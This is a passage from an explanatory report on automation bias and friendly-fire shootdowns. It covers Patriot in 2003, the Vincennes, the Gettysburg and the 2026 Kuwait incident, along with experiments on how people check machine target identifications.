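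This is Hawley's own account of what he foresaw, and the version he and his colleagues published in 2005 discusses the 2003 war, so readers cannot tell from it exactly what he wrote in 1992. But a report he wrote for the Army soon afterwards supports him. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, Hawley (1994) warned that badly designed automation can leave operators with a poor grasp of the situation and let their skills decay, so that they notice abnormal events late and take too long to choose a response. He added that these problems often appear only in critical events and at a high operating tempo.

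The same report says air defence allows too little time to do without computer support, so Hawley was not arguing for a return to manual control. The report proposed studying "flexible" automation, in which operators could hand individual tasks to the computer when they were busy and take them back later. Patriot had only a single switch between modes, so its operators could not divide the work this way.

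The 2005 paper explains why having a person watch the screen does not solve the problem. Even highly motivated people struggle to keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little is happening on it. Designers sometimes ask operators to keep a log, but people can write entries without thinking about what they mean. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss after the invasion, described the watch in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

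### Hawley's causal model

Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how the Army had got into a position where the shootdowns were almost inevitable. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry papers, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. Their explanation starts years before the war:

1. Designers automated functions without asking what that would do to the operators' job. This is what Parasuraman and Riley called automation "abuse", and Hawley calls it undisciplined automation.
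2. The Army did not act on the misclassifications that turned up in tests, and an official inquiry found "blind faith in technology" among developers and users.
3. After 1991, Patriot units developed a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question.
4. Crews trained by rote drill, and the Army's assignment practices put inexperienced people in key positions at both battery and battalion level.
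5. At the console, the crews relied on the machine more than they should have.

Drill is useful for much of an air-defence soldier's work. Packing up a battery, moving it and setting it up again are fixed sequences, and crews get faster at them with practice. The Army taught air battles in much the same way and graded crews on whether they completed the procedure, so a crew could score well without ever having to decide whether a label on the screen made sense. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

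Hawley acknowledges that human-factors specialists failed too. In 2007 he reviewed two decades of their assessments of Patriot and found that they had kept examining controls, symbols and questionnaires while the operator's job changed from running the system to supervising it. Related problems did appear in test results, but the usual response was to call them isolated training issues that could be fixed later, and most were never fixed.

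The model has two weaknesses as evidence. Vane had already complained of "absolute trust in automation" when he commissioned the study, so the team began with a diagnosis and ended with much the same one. The team also meant the model as a broad explanation, so it does not reconstruct what each operator did. The Hornet case showed that an officer can distrust the machine and still set off a launch by misunderstanding its mode. The model's early steps are better supported than its last one, because they rest on test reports and training practices that predate the deaths.

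### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

A second inquiry looked at the whole air-defence network. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, published a short summary of a classified report by its task force on Patriot. The task force judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the ninth was probably successful too. No missile caused damage or killed anyone.

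The task force then named three shortfalls:

- **Identification.** Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". The same thing had happened in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had ever put enough effort into fixing it.
- **Situational awareness.** Patriot, the Air Force's radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships did not reliably share and match their tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", with a link only to its battalion headquarters, and sometimes a weak one.
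- **Operating philosophy.** Patriot's protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The task force thought that this design would be needed against heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the war of 2003.

The first two were problems across the American forces. The Army briefing reported by Government Executive said that queries had overloaded aircraft transponders in earlier exercises. It also urged "every effort" to avoid "autonomous fire units". Government Executive took this as advice against automatic mode, but the briefing may have meant batteries cut off from their headquarters, which is how the RAF Board used "autonomous".

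These shortfalls made the third more dangerous, because they left even a sceptical crew with little to check the label against.

### Two errors in 41,000 sorties

The task force's figures can make Patriot look either very safe or very dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two of them:

2 ÷ 41,000 = 0.005%, or about one sortie in 20,000

But Patriot engaged only eleven targets, of which nine were missiles:

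2 ÷ (2 + 9) = 18%

Both figures are correct, but the first is closer to what a pilot wants to know before taking off, and the second to what an operator needs to know before firing.

The second figure depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy launches. Suppose the coalition flies the same sorties and Patriot makes the same two errors, but the number of enemy missiles it engages varies:

| Enemy missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft shot down | Share of sorties wrongly engaged | Share of engagements that were wrong |
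|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.005% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 50 | 2 | 0.005% | 4% |
| 200 | 2 | 0.005% | 1% |

The accuracy of Patriot and its crews does not change from row to row. Against 200 missiles, an operator who trusts the system is right 99 times in 100. To reach that level against nine missiles, Patriot would have had to cut its wrongful engagements by a factor of 22, to about one for every 450,000 sorties. If the Army prepares for the conditions in the last row but fights in those of the second, it will trust Patriot too much, even if its engineers have measured the error rate perfectly.

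A sortie is only a rough measure of exposure. With some 60 batteries in the field, the task force thought Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The error rate per observation would then be far below 0.005%, too low for any affordable test to measure. The task force concluded that even very unlikely failures would produce some shootdowns, so aircraft needed other protection, such as safe corridors for their return.

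Two wrongful shootdowns also give only a rough estimate of the rate. If a campaign like that of 2003 produced two on average, about one such campaign in seven would have none by chance. The absence of fratricide in 1991 was therefore weak evidence that automatic mode was safe, though the Army treated it as reassuring.

### The case for automatic operation

The number of aircraft that human control would save and the number of missiles it would let through are a better guide to which mode to use than the percentages, because losing two aircraft is just as bad when Patriot has also stopped 200 missiles. Suppose that requiring an operator's consent would have prevented both shootdowns in 2003 but let through one enemy missile in twenty. With nine missiles, the chance that any would get through is a little more than one in three. With 200, about ten would get through, and each could hit a barracks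 or a city. Nobody has published the real figures, but the advantage of automatic mode grows with the size of the attack.

Approving each shot also takes time. If an operator needs ten seconds for each decision and twelve missiles arrive within a minute, he can deal with only six of them. Hawley agrees that large numbers of incoming ballistic missiles, known as a saturation attack, clearly require a high level of automation, because operators who insist on approving each shot could be overwhelmed.

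He also warns of the opposite of the error he found in 2003. Operators who trust the system too little may supervise it so closely that they keep it from responding as an attack requires. The day after White's death, Echo Battery's commanders did not fire at fifteen apparent missiles. They were probably right, but the same decision in a real mass attack could have gotten them killed.

The task force wanted operators to have more control, but it also expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and aircraft arriving together, which is when operators will have the least time. A force could require an operator's consent to fire in a light attack and let the system fire automatically in a heavy one, but someone would have to recognise which kind of attack it was and remember to switch back. On the first night of the 2003 war, it would not have been obvious which mode to use. By 2 April, when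 White died, commanders had two weeks of evidence that Iraq was launching few missiles and flying no aircraft.

### What the Army changed after 2003

The Air Force made the most restrictive change. It withdrew Patriot's authority to fire during the invasion, and in 2017 Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in force. An Air Force controller can see more of the airspace than a battery can, which helps with the isolation the task force described, but waiting for the controller's permission delays firing.

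The Army made a more precise change to the software, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). A setting called Weapon Safe replaced launcher standby, which had failed in the Hornet case. Weapon Safe also holds fire, but an operator must explicitly consent before the system engages a track, so an order to get ready can no longer act as an order to fire.

The Army also tried to move the decision out of the battery's control van. In Hawley's 2007 account, air defenders had come to accept that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement by themselves. They added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post, similar in concept to the combat information center on the Navy's Aegis cruisers. The new center had to give a better picture of the airspace without using up the time to act. Hawley says the crew in the Tornado case had less than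 ten seconds, while the RAF Board said about one minute. They may have been timing different parts of the engagement, but either figure leaves a second team little time to contribute.

The Army tested the new centre along with a major software upgrade. The unit trained for the test in 2005 and 2006, completing its scheduled events without reaching the required standard. During the test, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The organisers rewrote parts of the scenario to suit what the crews could do, which made it harder to tell whether a failure came from the software or from poor preparation.

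That result bears on how far trust explains the original shootdowns. By 2006 any Patriot soldier would have known that the system had killed friendly airmen, yet the errors recurred. Even an operator who knows that a machine can be wrong needs practice with difficult cases and a way to check its classifications before he can tell when it is wrong.

Hawley's team met strong pressure to approve the upgrade and leave the fixes for later. Army procedure made it easier to put off fixing training problems than faulty equipment. For a hardware fault, the program manager had to produce a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator tracked its progress. If a test showed that crews were badly trained, the evaluator could tell the commands responsible but could not require them to act.

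Training improved in some ways. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to the course, and instructors began showing trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School also tried out a course based on deliberate practice, in which expert soldiers coached an operational unit, with good results. Units then gained access to the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important. After a later Patriot test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, Michael Gilmore, likewise said that the system needed more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

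In 2017 Hawley called the Army's acceptance that Patriot is not always right perhaps the most important change of all, but he complained that the Army had not made the changes that should follow from it. Courses were not substantially longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. He wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The official requirement for "positive human control" had no clear definition, and in his experience officials considered it met if there was "a warm body" at the console.

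### Patriot in the 2026 war

The Defense Science Board had expected a new system to absorb Patriot by about 2015, but American forces were still relying heavily on Patriot against Iranian missiles and drones in 2026, according to Military Times' *Patriot air defense interception is costly*. By August, Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* was calling the conflict with Iran the largest air and missile defence fight in the country's history. Automatic mode was meant for heavy attacks, and this fight was much closer to one than the 2003 war had been.

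Dahm (2026), in *How wasteful the US air defense in the Persian Gulf is*, quotes President Zelensky of Ukraine as saying that the United States and its allies fired more than 800 Patriot missiles in the first three days. An anonymous Ukrainian officer said that they used up to eight on a single target. Even at eight per target, 800 interceptors would mean about 100 targets, eleven times the number of missiles Patriot engaged in the whole 2003 invasion. Zelensky's figure is a claim by an interested party, since he was offering Ukraine's own methods to the Gulf states at the time.

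There is little public evidence of how crews used automatic mode in this war. The most direct claim is in Kikar HaShabbat's *24 מיליון דולר כדי להפיל כטב"ם צעצוע*, an Israeli news article about Ukrainian instructors sent to advise the Gulf states. The instructors reportedly said that forces there sometimes left their systems in automatic mode while the crews took cover, whereas Ukrainians kept every interception under tight manual control. The article does not name the systems or countries. Censor.NET's *Ukrainians are shocked by way 8 Patriot missiles are launched*, which summarises a report in The Times with many of the same details, does not mention automatic mode.

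The claim is plausible because it had happened before. Government Executive reported that the Patriot whose radar targeted an American F-16 in March 2003 was running automatically because its crew had gone to take cover. Soldiers under bombardment have good reason to take cover, but automatic mode is supervised only if someone is there to stop a launch.

The Ukrainian comparison is harder to interpret. Hawley maintains that a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and complex for a person to control step by step. If Ukrainian crews do control every interception, either he underestimated what experienced operators can do or "manual" means a final consent like the one Weapon Safe requires. Ukraine's crews have had years of constant practice, which Hawley said American crews lacked.

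The Army is replacing some of the equipment that left batteries isolated. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, a new radar for Patriot's interceptors will look in all directions at once and share its data through a common command network. The Army planned more operational tests for fiscal year 2026, which DOT&E will cover in a classified report.

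## Shootdowns attributed mainly to human misidentification: Vincennes, Gettysburg and Kuwait

Closer human control over each shot, an obvious remedy for Patriot's errors of 2003, does not always prevent misidentification. US Navy officers had that control in 1988, when the captain of the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, and in 2024, when the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter. In March 2026 three more American fighters went down over Kuwait, reportedly after a single allied pilot fired on them.

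### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

Both cruisers carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles and can track many objects at once. Its operators sit at consoles in the combat information center, where the captain also commands the ship in combat.

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and Iran's air force. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot the plane down with two missiles.

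Aegis had recorded on tape the radar data and every button the operators pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares those tapes with the crew's testimony. It consists of an inquiry by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and comments by his superiors.

| | What the tapes recorded | What the captain heard |
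|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A rapid descent, in the last half minute |
| IFF | Mode 3, with the code the control tower had assigned | Mode 2, with a code that US intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside an airway 20 nautical miles wide, about three miles from its centre line | A turn off the route into an attack position |
| Type of aircraft | Nothing, since Aegis could not determine it | An F-14 |

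The F-14 report probably began with a real signal from the wrong aircraft. The operator who identified tracks used an IFF control unit that received replies from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as a target approached. He had set it to the distance of Bandar Abbas. Radio signals traveled unusually far in that day's weather, so the unit may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The Mode 2 reply appeared only once, or perhaps twice. One officer suggested that the approaching aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody else in the center questioned the F-14 label.

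The altitude error has no such explanation, because the petty officer who kept calling out a descent had a console that would have shown the aircraft climbing. General George Crist, then head of Central Command, attributed his reports to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people discard information that conflicts with what they expect. Three other men supported the descent report, but Fogarty's team could not tell whether they had reached that view independently.

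This was close to the opposite of automation bias, because the machine's measurements were right and the men relied instead on what they heard from each other. The captain's main adviser on air defence could also have checked the altitude on his own console, but he passed on the descent report as fact. The Pentagon faulted him for not verifying what he told the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

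### Why an F-14 seemed plausible

The crew would have had some doubt about the aircraft even if they had read their consoles perfectly. The Airbus was flying at about 380 knots, and the investigators noted that Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode 3 transponder codes and followed civilian airways. The airliner did not answer radio warnings, but the Navy had briefed ships entering the Gulf that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military distress frequency. Some warnings also went out on the civilian distress frequency, but ships' warnings at the time did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

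The timing was unlucky as well. Flight 655 took off at 6:47 GMT, 27 minutes late, which made it harder to match to the airline schedule. The takeoff was also close to 7:00, when an F-14 patrol from Bandar Abbas had begun on three of the previous four days, according to the investigators' log.

Recent experience also gave the crew reason to expect a military aircraft. American ships in the region had challenged 150 contacts by radio in the month before the shootdown, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two airliners. However, those figures cover only contacts that crews had already found suspicious. About 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre in a single week of July.

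A standing Navy instruction told ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Flight 655 therefore had a hostile label before anyone mentioned an F-14, much as Patriot's software counted a missing IFF reply against the Tornado. The rules of engagement required positive identification before a ship fired, unless an aircraft showed hostile intent. An aircraft that flew straight at the ship and ignored warnings could appear to do so. Crist later ordered the standing instruction corrected.

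An automatic rule might have been less likely than the crew to classify the Airbus as an enemy. The declassified report lists one that would have marked an aircraft as an assumed enemy if it flew above 55,000 feet at more than 1,150 knots, and the Airbus was far below both limits. Censors blacked out parts of the list, so other rules may have applied.

### Whether the false reports decided the shot

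Captain Will Rogers learned of the approaching aircraft about four minutes before he fired. He told his superiors that he would engage at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. When it reached that distance, he waited nearly two more minutes, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. During that delay the *Vincennes* crew wrongly reported that the aircraft was diving, whereas the RAF Board thought that a short delay in the Tornado case would probably have corrected the machine's label.

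Rogers had little chance to check it himself. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots was throwing books and loose equipment off the desks. He was watching the gunboats on one of the center's large screens, which could not show an aircraft's altitude in real time. He relied on his air-defence adviser, whom he had moved from the usual post to one whose duties included talking to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer took over the old post, and Crist thought the change removed a second check on the operators' reports.

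Crist and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a dive might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it would have settled the matter. Crowe argued that the aircraft would still have been presumed hostile without the F-14 label, and that it could have attacked from its true altitude. His argument is strong against the idea that one operator's mistake caused the disaster. It also shifts responsibility up to whoever wrote the rule that every aircraft from Iran be presumed hostile, though Crowe did not draw that conclusion. He mainly blamed Iran for starting the surface battle and letting an airliner fly into it.

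Crist and Crowe still held that Rogers had acted correctly on the information he had. Crist had censured one officer, but Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter of censure and the Secretary of Defense agreed, according to another copy of the report released by the U.S. Department of Defense. Crowe also wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which would have given the captain more information from the system and more reason to doubt his crew. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon would change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

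### The Gettysburg and its faulty IFF

In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the *Harry S. Truman* carrier strike group in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen, had been firing missiles and drones at American ships for more than a year. The carrier's aircraft struck Houthi targets on the evening of the 21st, and the Houthis responded sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. An American official said the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

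In the early hours of the 22nd, local time, F/A-18s were returning to the carrier. The *Gettysburg*'s crew mistook one for a Houthi cruise missile and fired. The pilot and weapons officer watched the interceptor turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at another F/A-18. The second jet's crew considered ejecting but tried to outrun the missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them after its motor burned out. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

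The Navy released a 152-page investigation a year later, with the names and many of the conclusions blacked out. According to the investigation, the ship had lost several ways of recognising friendly aircraft. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of IFF faults, which included stale replies and replies that did not appear. The people on watch did not know that the IFF was failing. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was also unreliable. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) says it had been down for about three hours that evening.

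Other sources of information were also weak. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead had radar problems. People on the *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and they tagged the two returning jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". The investigation blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, along with distractions on watch.

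Because of that belief, the *Gettysburg*'s crew appear to have treated a blank display as evidence of a missile, but their IFF had failed, so the missing reply was not evidence either way. Suppose a working system gets a reply from 95% of friendly aircraft and from no missiles, and the crew thinks a friend and a missile equally likely before sending a query. Getting no reply would then make a missile about 20 times as likely as a friend, but with a dead receiver the two would still be equally likely.

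The strike group did have some correct information. At about the time of the first shot, a military lawyer on the group's staff noticed blue tracks, the symbol for friendly aircraft, where a cruise missile was supposed to be. Then a voice said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to TWZ, the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The strike group's watch officer gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. An immediate order might have come too late for the first jet, but it could have protected the aircraft still in the air.

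### The Navy's verdict on the captain

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three causes of the shootdown. The cruiser *Gettysburg* had too few chances to train with the strike group, the group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly when they think someone is making a mistake. The *Gettysburg* had worked with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it in the Red Sea a few days before the shootdown. It took no part in planning that night's strike. A strike group official told investigators that the ships never had time to find out that something did not work and try something else.

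The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". They acknowledged the broken equipment but said he could have understood and reduced the risks it created. The Navy had already removed him from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some responsibility, saying he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

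The Navy judged the Gettysburg's captain by a stricter standard than the one applied to Rogers. Crowe asked what a reasonable officer would have done given what Rogers believed at the time. The 2025 investigators asked whether the shot was right given the "totality of information available". Rogers would probably have failed that test too, because consoles a few steps away showed accurate altitude data. The stricter test gives captains a reason to make sure that good information reaches them, but, as Hawley objected in the Hornet case, an inquiry can assemble a picture that no one had during the engagement.

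Officials stressed that all four accidents during the carrier's deployment were preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The tempo still mattered because it left little time to train together or repair equipment, and these effects built up for weeks before any crew had to make a split-second decision.

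The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis problems and begun 15 training initiatives. An officer told reporters that the IFF software problem had affected ships across the fleet. Calling the shootdown purely a human error would therefore be misleading, even though a person made the final decision.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The first official account of the Kuwait shootdown, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), said on 2 March that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot down three F-15Es during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six aircrew ejected and survived. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and CENTCOM said it was under investigation.

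Within days, The Wall Street Journal and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* says that the Journal relied on three people familiar with the first findings and that Reuters could not confirm the story. The F/A-18 account does not necessarily conflict with the earlier one, which referred to "air defenses". Many people took that term to mean missiles fired from the ground, but fighters are also part of a country's air defenses.

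Some physical evidence supports the later reports. Air Data News describes images of an F-15E falling with its rear fuselage on fire and both tail fins missing. Analysts thought short-range heat-seeking missiles fired from behind could have caused this damage. Kuwaiti F/A-18s were hunting drones at the time. But the images appear to show only one of the three aircraft, and officials have not confirmed the type of weapon.

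The reason for the mistake is less clear. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) cites the Journal's source as saying that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar detected the American jets flying towards them. A drone had recently killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port. If a controller on the ground told the pilot that the jets were hostile, the misidentification may have begun before he saw them. If he identified them himself, he misjudged them at close range, at around seven in the morning.

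Officials have confirmed little beyond "friendly fire". In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still relied on unnamed sources for its account of one of the pilots. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported on 24 September that the Congressional Research Service lists all three losses as friendly fire. That entry does not establish who fired or why, and there was no sign by then of a published final finding.

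If the press reports are right, the Kuwait case is the clearest test of close human control, because the pilot had to launch each missile himself. A mistaken belief could still have led to the loss of three aircraft. The *Gettysburg* similarly repeated its error when it fired at a second jet about a minute after firing at the first. Human approval of every shot gives little extra protection if each approval rests on the same false belief.

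### Does the Navy's approach work better than the Army's?

Kahn and colleagues use Aegis and Patriot to show how organisations can encourage or discourage automation bias. The two systems have similar modes. In one Aegis setting, the system identifies threats and notifies the crew, who must fire manually. In another, called Auto-Special, it fires on any target that meets preset conditions unless someone stops it, as Patriot does in automatic mode. But the services use the systems differently. In this account, the Army's doctrine and training favoured the machine's decisions, while the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track and made clear that they were responsible.

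The comparison is useful but overstates what Aegis did in 1988. Kahn and colleagues say that the system identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft and the crew failed to recognise this. Crowe wrote that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft and left that decision to people. The tapes contained a code consistent with an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft could send codes in the same mode. A better reading would have given the crew grounds for doubt but would not have identified the aircraft.

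The contrast with Patriot is also not clear-cut. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken engagement. Hawley attributes the two fatal shootdowns to automatic mode. If a person did confirm either of those two engagements, then the Army too shot down a friendly aircraft with a human in the loop.

Their study came out in November 2024, a month before the *Gettysburg* fired on friendly jets. The shootdown supports their conclusion that neither approach prevents every accident. It also shows a weakness in describing the Navy's approach as a bias towards the human. The *Gettysburg*'s officers kept the decision to fire, but they relied on IFF and Link 16 to identify friendly aircraft and trusted both systems after the systems had begun to fail. The officers over-trusted machines even though, as far as the published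 accounts show, no machine recommended the shot.

A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues had warned crews that IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning and told them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. But it added that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." In a heavy attack, crews would usually be short of time and so would have to treat a missing reply as hostile, even though the equipment might be at fault.

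The number of wrongful shots does not show whether the Army or the Navy did better. Air Force Times reported that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, while Patriot engaged only nine real missiles in 2003. Wrongful shots would therefore probably make up a smaller share of the Navy's engagements even if its crews were just as likely to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. A fair comparison would require the number of friendly aircraft each system tracked and how often it had a chance to mistake one, which neither service has published.

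The causes are easier to compare:

| | Patriot, 2003 | *Vincennes* | *Gettysburg* | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | The Tornado's set failed, and the battery had no Mode 1 codes | An operator linked another aircraft's reply to the airliner | The ship's equipment was faulty and the watch did not know | No public finding |
| Situational awareness | The Tornado's battery was largely cut off from headquarters | The captain depended on spoken reports | Link 16 was unreliable, and people thought the jets had landed | No public finding |
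| Expectation of attack | Crews feared Iraqi missiles | The ship was in a gunfight and had warnings of a holiday attack | The Houthis were retaliating | Iranian missiles and drones were arriving |
| False label from software | Yes for the Tornado, and probably a false track for the Hornet | No | Not reported | Not reported |
| Decision to fire | Crews relied on automatic mode, according to Hawley | The captain | The captain | Reportedly a pilot |

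In every case, the forces that fired reasonably expected an attack. IFF problems and a poor picture of the airspace also contributed on both cruisers, as they did in the Tornado shootdown. Patriot differs because its software produced a false label and its automatic mode could launch a missile based on that label. Requiring a person's consent to fire, as the Army's Weapon Safe setting does, would prevent automatic launches, but it would not help that person judge whether the label is correct.

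The cases therefore needed different fixes. Tighter classification criteria could have protected the Tornado, but they would not have protected Flight 655, because people had mislabelled it. An altitude arrow on the large screen might have helped Rogers. It would not have helped the crew of the *Gettysburg*, who needed a clear warning that their IFF had failed. Two decades earlier, after the loss of the Tornado, the head of RAF Strike Command had asked for much the same warning in the cockpit.

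## Experiments on how well people check a machine's target identification

An inquiry into a shootdown examines a case in which a machine's wrong identification led to a launch. It reveals little about how often crews catch such errors, or whether the same crew would have done better without the machine. Experiments can address both questions, because researchers decide when the machine is wrong and can have some participants work without it. However, most participants have been students or online volunteers, and no lives depended on their decisions.

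### Watching gauges with a computer's help

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes such an experiment. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint. For half of the students, a computer also announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the computer could be wrong but said that the gauges and map were always right.

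Each student faced 100 events over eight flights. The computer did not flag six of them, and for another six it gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or map.

- **Missed events:** When the computer was silent, students who had its help missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, or 41%. Students working without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%.
- **Wrong instructions:** Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, or 65%. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

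The students underestimated the computer, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. They probably relied on its messages because they were busy with the joystick and wanted to avoid looking at the gauges. This result fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance well, since the students relied on the computer too much even though they trusted it too little.

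The students with the computer did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the findings as a warning about modern cockpits. The computer group gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about six on the 12 where the computer failed. The computer was therefore a net benefit if all errors were equally serious, but slightly harmful if errors were twice as serious when it failed. In air defence the difference in seriousness could be much larger, because a wrong instruction might be to fire on a friendly aircraft.

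*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports a similar trade-off in a task where participants looked for aircraft on conflicting paths. Participants with an aid were more accurate than those working manually when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong.

### Redirecting Tomahawk missiles

An early experiment on a weapon interface concerned a new version of the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile that operators would be able to redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, so the designers considered having a computer recommend which one to send to a new target. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, tested the idea on 64 engineering students, using printed charts instead of a working system.

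The students trained for about an hour and a half and had to pass a quiz. Each then chose a missile twice, once from a plain chart of the candidates and once from a chart on which the computer had ranked the best three. The researchers gave half of the students additional intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account, which made its recommendation wrong.

The ranking made students faster, and they were no slower when it was wrong, so the conflicting intelligence did not seem to make them stop and think. Students who got a wrong recommendation also chose the wrong missile significantly more often (*p* = 0.024), but it is not clear that the ranking caused this. They had extra intelligence to weigh, which could have made the choice harder even without the ranking. A better test would compare them with students who had the same intelligence but no ranking.

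Cummings and Guerlain acknowledged that their result did not establish cause and effect, but they left the ranking out of the next prototype. The computer would still find the missiles that could reach the target in time, a laborious search with a definite answer, and the operator would choose among them. Cummings and Guerlain cited an experiment on aircraft icing by Sarter and Schroeder, in which correct advice helped pilots but wrong advice left them worse off than no advice. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that displays show the state of the aircraft instead of telling the pilot what to do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

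### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an online experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. Details such as the shape of the tail distinguished the two. After five practice rounds, participants did ten timed rounds, with seven or ten seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft hidden.

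After most answers, participants received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. In fact, they decided at random whether the advice would be right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know just enough about AI to think they understand it.

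Switching to the algorithm's answer corrects an error if the advice is right and creates one if it is wrong. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who can hardly tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow an adviser described as well tested. Among participants who did poorly in practice, when taking the algorithm's advice changed whether they were right, the change was an improvement nearly 70% of the time for those with the most AI background, but only about half the time for those with little.

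### West Point cadets

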